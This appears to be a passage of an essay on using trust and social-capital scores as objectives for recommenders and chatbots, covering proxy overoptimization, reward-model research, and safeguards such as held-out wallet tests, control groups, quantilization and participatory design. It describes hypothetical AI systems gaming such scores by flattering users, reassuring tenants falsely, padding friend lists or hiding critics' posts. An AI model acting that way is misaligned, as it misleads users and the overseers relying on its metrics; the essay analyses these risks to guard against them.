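The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is the wrong aim. People do well to trust only those who are trustworthy, so a campaign to "rebuild trust" can do harm if it leaves the untrustworthy unchanged.

Two cases show what her distinction adds. In one, residents of a city badly underestimate how many lost wallets strangers return, as people in Toronto did, and a chatbot tells them the true figure. In the other, tenants have learned that few local landlords return deposits, and the chatbot reassures them. With invented but plausible numbers:

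| | Expected to behave well, before | Expected, after | Actually behave well | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets | 25% | 60% | 80% | 55 points | 20 points |
| Deposits | 30% | 65% | 30% | 0 points | 35 points |

Trust rises by 35 points in both cases, so an objective based on the survey would reward both equally. The people who lost wallets now see their city more accurately and might call the lost property office. The tenants were exactly right before, and will now hand over deposits they won't get back.

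One objection is that trust can be self-fulfilling. Neighbors who expect help are more likely to ask for it, and some people behave better when others rely on them, so an unjustified rise in trust might become justified. That seems plausible between neighbors, but calmer tenants give the landlords no new reason to reform. The landlords may have less reason now that the complaints have stopped, since tenants often get a lock repaired or a deposit returned because they distrust the landlord enough to complain.

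Even in the wallet case, an accurate average can mislead a person if strangers treat people like her worse than they treat others. Telling her that most people are decent would then be bad advice, even though it is true.

If an objective only rewarded a small gap between expectations and behavior, a town where everyone steals and everyone knows it would get a perfect score. A sensible objective would also have to include trustworthiness itself, which requires evidence about how landlords and strangers act.

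### A friend recommender

Measures of social capital seem harder to inflate by persuasion, because they count relationships instead of opinions. But suppose a social network made economic connectedness the objective of its friend suggestions.

A worse-off user with 100 friends, 39 of them better off, would have a score of 39% ÷ 50% = 0.78, about the national figure. If the recommender suggested better-off people who tend to accept requests from anyone, and she added 20 of them, she would have 59 better-off friends out of 120 (49.2%). Her score would rise to 0.98, the same as Minneapolis's.

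She has never communicated with any of the 20. Before the change, she was in regular contact with ten people, three of them better off. If the score counted only those ten, it would be 0.6 (30% ÷ 50%) both before and after the change.

The original data were informative because most links were between people who had already met somewhere, such as school or work. The recommender creates links between people who have not met. Counting only each person's ten closest friends hardly changed Chetty and colleagues' ranking of counties, but nobody had been trying to increase those links, so that check may not hold once the measure becomes a target.

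If two of the 20 new links turned into friendships, the recommender would have done some good, but the score would have overstated it tenfold. The company could require an exchange of messages before a link counts. That would help until the app began prompting everyone to send birthday greetings, since those exchanges would count too. Asking users whom they would turn to for help finding a job would come much closer to the goal, but few people would answer, and the recommender would have far less data to learn from.

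### Losing the thing itself

In the examples so far, the score changed while trust or friendship did not. Campbell also warned that using an indicator to make decisions can damage the social process it is meant to measure. The evidence that AI systems do this is still indirect, but it is easy to see several ways they could.

A community's trust score rises when distrustful people leave it. In a forum of 1,000 members where 600 say that most people can be trusted, driving out 200 of the others raises the share from 60% to 75%. A moderation system rewarded for the score could do this by hiding their posts until they left. This would change the forum itself, whereas a survey that failed to reach those members would only mismeasure it. If the members who left were the ones who had complained about a dishonest treasurer, the rest would be less likely to hear about the next one.

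A gentler way to get a similar result is to make people's social circles more uniform. People often find it easier to trust those who resemble them, so a recommender could raise trust within groups by sorting a town into groups of similar people. This might even show up as trust in strangers on the standard survey question. In Landesvatter and Bauer's survey, the 31% of respondents who had pictured someone they knew scored about 6 points higher. If software narrowed everyone's social life until the other 69% also pictured someone they knew, and their scores rose by 6 points too, the average would rise by about 4 points even though the town had lost some of its bridging ties.

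Measuring trust can also damage it. Surveys are slow, so a company that wanted to measure trust in real time would be tempted to analyze private messages or track who meets whom. People who found out would have good reason to distrust the company, and perhaps to say less to each other. Constant monitoring also makes it harder to learn who is trustworthy. If a clerk returns a wallet in view of a security camera, colleagues who have only seen the clerk under surveillance can't tell whether the reason was honesty or the camera.

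### When mild optimization helps

A flawed proxy can still be useful. At a correlation of 0.29, an option one standard deviation above average on the score is expected to be 0.29 standard deviations above average on the goal. In the example of the buggy app, choosing from the top ten worked much better than choosing at random. Gao and colleagues' gold score rose before it fell. Optimizing a decent proxy a little will often work better than not using one.

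*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the goal across ordinary behavior, as faster traffic usually does with shorter commutes. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in training a language model, optimizing such a proxy without restraint broke the correlation and produced worse results than ordinary behavior. Adding a penalty for straying from ordinary behavior guarantees a minimum improvement in the goal. The stronger the original correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. The paper also finds that the penalty works better if it covers the situations a system brings about as well as the actions it takes.

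Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a compatible result for proxies that omit some of the attributes people care about. Near the starting point, raising the proxy score improves the outcome, provided that the proxy includes the attributes people currently care about most and the system reduces the others only when doing so raises the score.

These results suggest that a trust score works as an objective only under fairly demanding conditions. The correlation has to reflect a cause that the system can act on, and the changes have to be small enough that people's lives still resemble the ones in the data. The score should have an upper limit, and the system shouldn't be able to manipulate the people who answer. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came close to meeting these conditions because none of its algorithms was rewarded for trusting answers. Its gain in trust was fragile, but it could be real.

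Knowing when to stop optimizing is the harder problem. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they could use their gold model to score any answer. A company has no gold model for trust, only slow surveys that need huge samples. If it kept adjusting its feed to raise a score, it could pass the point where trust peaks and not find out for a year or more.

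## Safeguards, and who chooses the measure

Several safeguards could help a company notice sooner that it has optimized too hard for a trust score, or limit the damage if it has. All of them have drawbacks, and someone still has to choose what to measure.

### Measurement by an outside body

The most obvious safeguard is to have someone outside the company do the measuring. This addresses the failure behind the World Bank's altered rankings, where the people producing the index answered to managers who wanted a particular result. A university or an independent statistics office would pick the sample, ask the questions and publish the answers whether or not the company liked them. It could also reach people an in-app survey misses, such as former users and people who never signed up.

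The outside body needs to know who uses the product and which version they have, so the company has to hand over personal data, which users may reasonably object to. Outside measurement also doesn't prevent coaching. Village officials in Jiangsu coached villagers even though the pollsters were outsiders, and a chatbot would have more opportunity to coach its users because it talks to them far more often than an official talks to villagers.

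### A held-out wallet test

Coaching is harder if the company doesn't know what the outside body will measure. A held-out indicator, which nobody uses to train a system or to choose between versions of it, shows whether an improvement in the training score extends to anything else.

Suppose a neighborhood app serves several towns and trains on the share of residents who say most people can be trusted. A university drops 1,100 wallets in those towns before the launch and another 1,100 two years later, without telling the company. It also asks residents how many wallets out of 100 they would expect strangers to return.

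| | Before | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Say most people can be trusted | 40% | 46% |
| Wallets residents expect strangers to return | 35% | 45% |
| Wallets strangers actually return | 60% | 60% |

Reported trust has risen, but the wallet return rate is flat. The margin of error on the change in returns is about 4 points, so the university can rule out a large improvement in how strangers behave, but not a small one. With only 100 wallets each time, the margin would be nearly 14 points and a flat result would mean very little.

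The company can't claim to have made the towns more honest, because the share of wallets returned didn't change. But that doesn't show that the app did harm either, since residents' expectations are now closer to the actual return rate. If strangers had returned only 30% of the wallets both times, the same rise in expectations would have made residents less accurate, and the company should then undo whatever it changed. The university therefore has to compare expectations with the actual return rate, not just check whether both went up.

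The test works only while nobody optimizes for it. If the app's engineers found out about it, they could award a badge for handing in lost property, which might raise returns without making anyone more honest about anything else. Repeatedly using the test to choose between versions of the app also makes its results less reliable. Suppose the company tries 20 versions that have no effect on honesty, tests each with 1,100 wallets and keeps the one with the highest return rate. Chance alone would put that version's return rate nearly 3 percentage points above the average.

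Secrecy conflicts with the transparency Stray wants, and the experimenters have to deceive whoever finds the wallets. The university could publish its methods and results afterward and use a different test next time. The wallet test also doesn't measure whether landlords return deposits, so one held-out measure isn't enough.

### Long-term control groups

Something other than the app, such as a local news story, might have changed what residents expected. A long-term control group helps to separate the app's effect from other causes. The company keeps a randomly selected group of users on the old version for a year or more. This also catches effects that reverse over time, as happened when Facebook switched off its demotion of clickbait.

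The company would need about 16,800 answers from the control group to detect a one-point effect on the trust question. That is half of what each group would need in an evenly split test, because the company can collect as many answers as it likes from everyone else. If 2% of users respond, the control group must contain 840,000 people. A platform with 84 million users could hold back that many, which is 1% of its users, but a small app couldn't.

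People in the control group still talk to everyone else, so the comparison misses any effect that spreads to them. The experiment also denies them a possible benefit and exposes everyone else to possible harm. If the company withholds a year's changes from the same group, it learns their combined effect but not which change caused it.

### Several indicators, and new ones over time

Using several indicators helps when a single proxy leaves something out, as users' ratings did in the three-week trial of flattering chatbots. The indicators should have different weaknesses. Three survey scales can all be wrong if respondents are afraid to answer honestly, but a survey, a count of lost wallets returned and a record of how many tenants got their deposits back are less likely to fail together.

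The company then needs a rule for when some indicators improve and others worsen. Averaging them lets a gain in one hide a loss in another. Blocking any change that makes an indicator significantly worse is stricter, but with ten independent indicators and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless change would set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms but let more real harm through.

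Another defense is to keep changing the indicators. Stray mentions emerging methods for designing metrics that resist gaming, but considers it more robust to monitor metrics continuously and replace them, so that people who have learned to exploit an old one lose their advantage. He adds that the world changes even without gaming, as when many machine learning models stopped working at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

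Replacing a measure breaks the long record that makes trust surveys valuable, and it gives a company with poor results an excuse to switch to a more favorable measure. An outside body could reduce both problems by setting the replacement dates in advance and running the old and new measures side by side for a year or two.

### A floor instead of a maximum

A company could also set a minimum level of trust and pursue its other goals as long as trust stays above it. This addresses overoptimization, because the company gains nothing by raising the score above the minimum. But it also gains nothing from real improvements above the minimum, and close to it the temptation to manipulate the score is as strong as ever. If the minimum is 40% and real trust is 41%, sampling error would also cause a survey of 1,000 people to wrongly report a breach about a quarter of the time.

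Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Its weakness is that a bad option can also score high enough to be accepted. In the example of Nadia's apartment building, repairing the lock scored 60 and talking her out of her worries scored 80. If any score above 55 is acceptable, both options pass, and the rule gives the app no reason to choose the repair.

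Quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the system pick at random from the highest-scoring 1% of an ordinary set of options, such as changes that a company's staff might suggest. The company with the buggy app did this when it chose from the top ten of its 1,000 versions. No option becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the ordinary set, so the expected harm can't grow more than a hundredfold.

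Even with that guarantee, if one in 1,000 staff suggestions would do serious damage, the system could still have up to a one in ten chance of picking a damaging one. A large platform makes many changes a year, so the ordinary options must be very safe to begin with. The system also gives up some of the benefit when the top-scoring option really is the best.

### Who decides now

At most platforms, the people who design the system also decide what counts as success. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, point out that users usually come in late, to test the designers' ideas, and often don't know they are in a test. When a company wants its system to do social good, the designers define social good and then judge whether the system achieved it. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and other affected people to help set the goals and to design and interpret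 the evaluations.

### WeBuildAI

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), which Stray takes as a template for involving a community, is a small example of this. It describes a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that matches surplus food from shops and other donors with charities and finds volunteers to deliver it. Its dispatchers often chose whichever charity was convenient, so 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, and no calculation could determine how much extra driving was worth it.

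The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the staff, charities, volunteers and donors. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities that differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and how recently the charity had received food. A program then found the weights on those factors that best predicted the person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and pick whichever model represented them better. Of the 15 who did this, ten preferred the program's model. One man kept his own rules, though they predicted his answers with 76% accuracy against the program's 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

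When a donation arrives, every model ranks the available charities, and a method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three charities, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the non-profit's staff, 24% to charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Suppose that everyone within a group agrees:

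| Group and votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | Nearby | Midway | Distant |
| Charities (24) | Distant | Midway | Nearby |
| Volunteers (19) | Midway | Nearby | Distant |
| Donors (11) | Distant | Midway | Nearby |

The midway charity wins with 46 + 24 + (19 × 2) + 11 = 119 points, against 111 for the nearby one and 70 for the distant one, even though only the volunteers put it first. The Borda rule tends to favor compromises, much as bridging-based ranking does.

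The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the charities that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

These are good results, but they come from a simulation, so they don't show whether volunteers would have turned up. They also don't show how much the voting contributed, because *WeBuildAI* compares the algorithm with dispatchers and random choice, not with a program using weights the researchers picked themselves. Such a program might have done just as well.

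The stronger case for participation is that people accepted the outcome. Participants said they trusted both the algorithm and the organization more after helping to build the algorithm. One volunteer, however, trusted the organization less once she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. An objective that rewarded trust would count her reaction as a failure, even though she had learned something true about the organization.

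A platform couldn't copy this process directly. The program needed about five seconds per donation, while a feed has to rank hundreds of posts almost instantly. Nobody could compare posts on the hundreds of factors a feed uses, and eight of the 23 participants left before the end even though the process used only eight factors. A more realistic version would pay a random panel of users to model broader trade-offs, such as how much privacy they would give up for better measurement, and hold a yearly vote to choose indicators and weights.

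*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that combine models from many contributors, suggests a similar Borda vote among those models but doesn't implement it. A panel would also need real power, because people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing, as *The Right to AI* (2025) warns.

### Democratic AI

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, tried using votes as the reward. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each round, players received coins and could keep them or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a payout rule divided it. One player received 10 coins a round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back 0.4 coins for each coin contributed (1.6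 ÷ 4), so each player earns more by keeping their coins, though the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

The team trained neural networks to imitate earlier players' behavior and gave these simulated players a voting rule also based on human data. It then trained an AI to find the payout rule that would win the most simulated votes. Finally, real people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money.

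| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Payouts in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payouts in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule from an AI trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People with about an hour's training in dividing the fund | 62.4% |

The winning rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did better than one who gave 5 out of 10. It paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half. In the most unequal groups, it had no clear advantage over its closest rival (47.4% of the votes). The AI trained on self-interested players favored the three poorer players so heavily that the richest one stopped contributing, which left the group with less to share. Koster and colleagues conclude that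 data on real people may be crucial for designing such rules.

Simulated voters would make this method much easier to scale than WeBuildAI. But players in the game had tried both rules and could judge them mostly by their payouts, while someone who has tried two feeds for a week can say which was more pleasant but not which would make the town more trusting. The AI in the game could win votes only by changing payouts. A feed or a chatbot can also change what voters believe, so votes on it could reward manipulation, just as thumbs-up ratings can.

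Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor a majority at a minority's expense. They consider this less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged players were the majority. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to keep control over putting policies into practice.

### Objections of principle

Even a well-measured and popular objective might be one that nobody should pursue. A company that sets out to make its users more trusting is trying to change an attitude they never asked it to change. Stray rightly argues that platforms already optimize something, so doing nothing isn't neutral, but that doesn't justify every method of raising trust. Telling residents how many wallets strangers return gives them a reason to change their minds, and it works just as well if they know why the company is telling them, whereas hiding crime reports works only if they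 don't know about it. Asking whether a method would still work if the company fully explained it rules out a lot of manipulation, but not all of it, since some people might happily keep listening to a chatbot they knew was flattering them.

Choosing the community is just as contentious. WeBuildAI gave no vote to the people who eat the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the matching worked, that the non-profit 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and that the charities' staff could speak for them. These reasons are understandable, but the people with perhaps the most at stake had no direct say, while 412 Food Rescue's staff had 46% of the votes. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more minority participants next. Selecting panel members at random would help a platform avoid relying on volunteers,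 but the platform must first decide whom to select from.

If a company samples only its users, it leaves out people like the residents of the formerly quiet street in Stray's example. An outside body could sample everyone in a town, whether or not they use the product. That works for a navigation app whose effects are local, but it is much harder for a social network, which could affect an election in a country where few people use it.

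Average trust can also hide a minority that is doing badly. Suppose trust rises from 50% to 54% among nine-tenths of a town and falls from 40% to 20% among the rest. The town's average still rises, from 49% to 50.6%. A separate floor for the minority's trust would catch the fall, but it would also give the company a reason to reassure people whose distrust may be justified. A floor on how well others treat the minority would be safer. Researchers could put names associated with different groups in deliberately lost wallets and check whether finders return them equally often. Each group would need its own large set of wallets, so the smallest groups would be the hardest to protect.

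The most serious objection is that anyone with the power to raise trust can also influence whom people trust. A government might want more trust in itself before an election, and a company might want more trust in its products. Accurate measurement doesn't solve this problem, because the goal can still be wrong.

Governments already try to shape social attitudes, for instance when schools teach children to cooperate, and this is one reply to the objection. But parents can read a curriculum and voters can replace the people who wrote it, whereas a ranking formula can be secret and can treat every person differently. The best protection seems to be to leave trust in governments and companies out of the objective and only monitor it. The objection is weaker for trust in strangers, because that trust is less directly useful to people in power.

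### Proposals and legal duties in 2025 and 2026

Carnegie UK's *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026) urges policymakers across the UK to make a collective wellbeing framework their primary approach to governing AI. It focuses on public-sector AI, where elected governments can set the goals and voters can hold them accountable, but acknowledges that private-sector AI also needs attention. In the United States, more than 60 organizations formed a Pro-Human AI Coalition shortly before the November 2026 midterms. Reisman (2026), in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, argues that pro-human AI must also be "pro-community", meaning that it helps people connect with one another. Companies do not have to follow any of these proposals.

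The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks from their services, including their algorithms, every year. They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, which include negative effects on civic discourse and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must also assess new features likely to affect these risks before launching them, undergo independent audits and publish the results.

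The law resembles a minimum standard more than an objective, since it requires companies to limit harm, not to raise a score. It refers to the wellbeing of individuals, not of communities, and doesn't require companies to use any particular indicator of trust. However, according to an explanatory passage in the law, companies should, where appropriate, involve representatives of their users and of "groups potentially impacted by their services", which could include people who don't use those services.

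The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, published its second annual report on these risks in July. The Board warns that recommender systems designed to maximize engagement may lead to compulsive use. It also relays a concern from civil society groups that disinformation reduces young people's trust in public authorities, and another concern that platforms may harm civic discourse by making political posts less visible. A company that hid political posts to raise trust in the authorities could improve its trust score while harming civic discourse. The Board lists the measures that companies report, but doesn't yet call any of them good practice.

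Companies still write their own risk assessments. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil society organizations Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in how the second round of assessments, published in November 2025, covered civic discourse and elections. The law also lets approved researchers request platforms' data to study these risks. A university could use that data to compare what a platform changed with trust surveys and wallet counts that the platform doesn't control.
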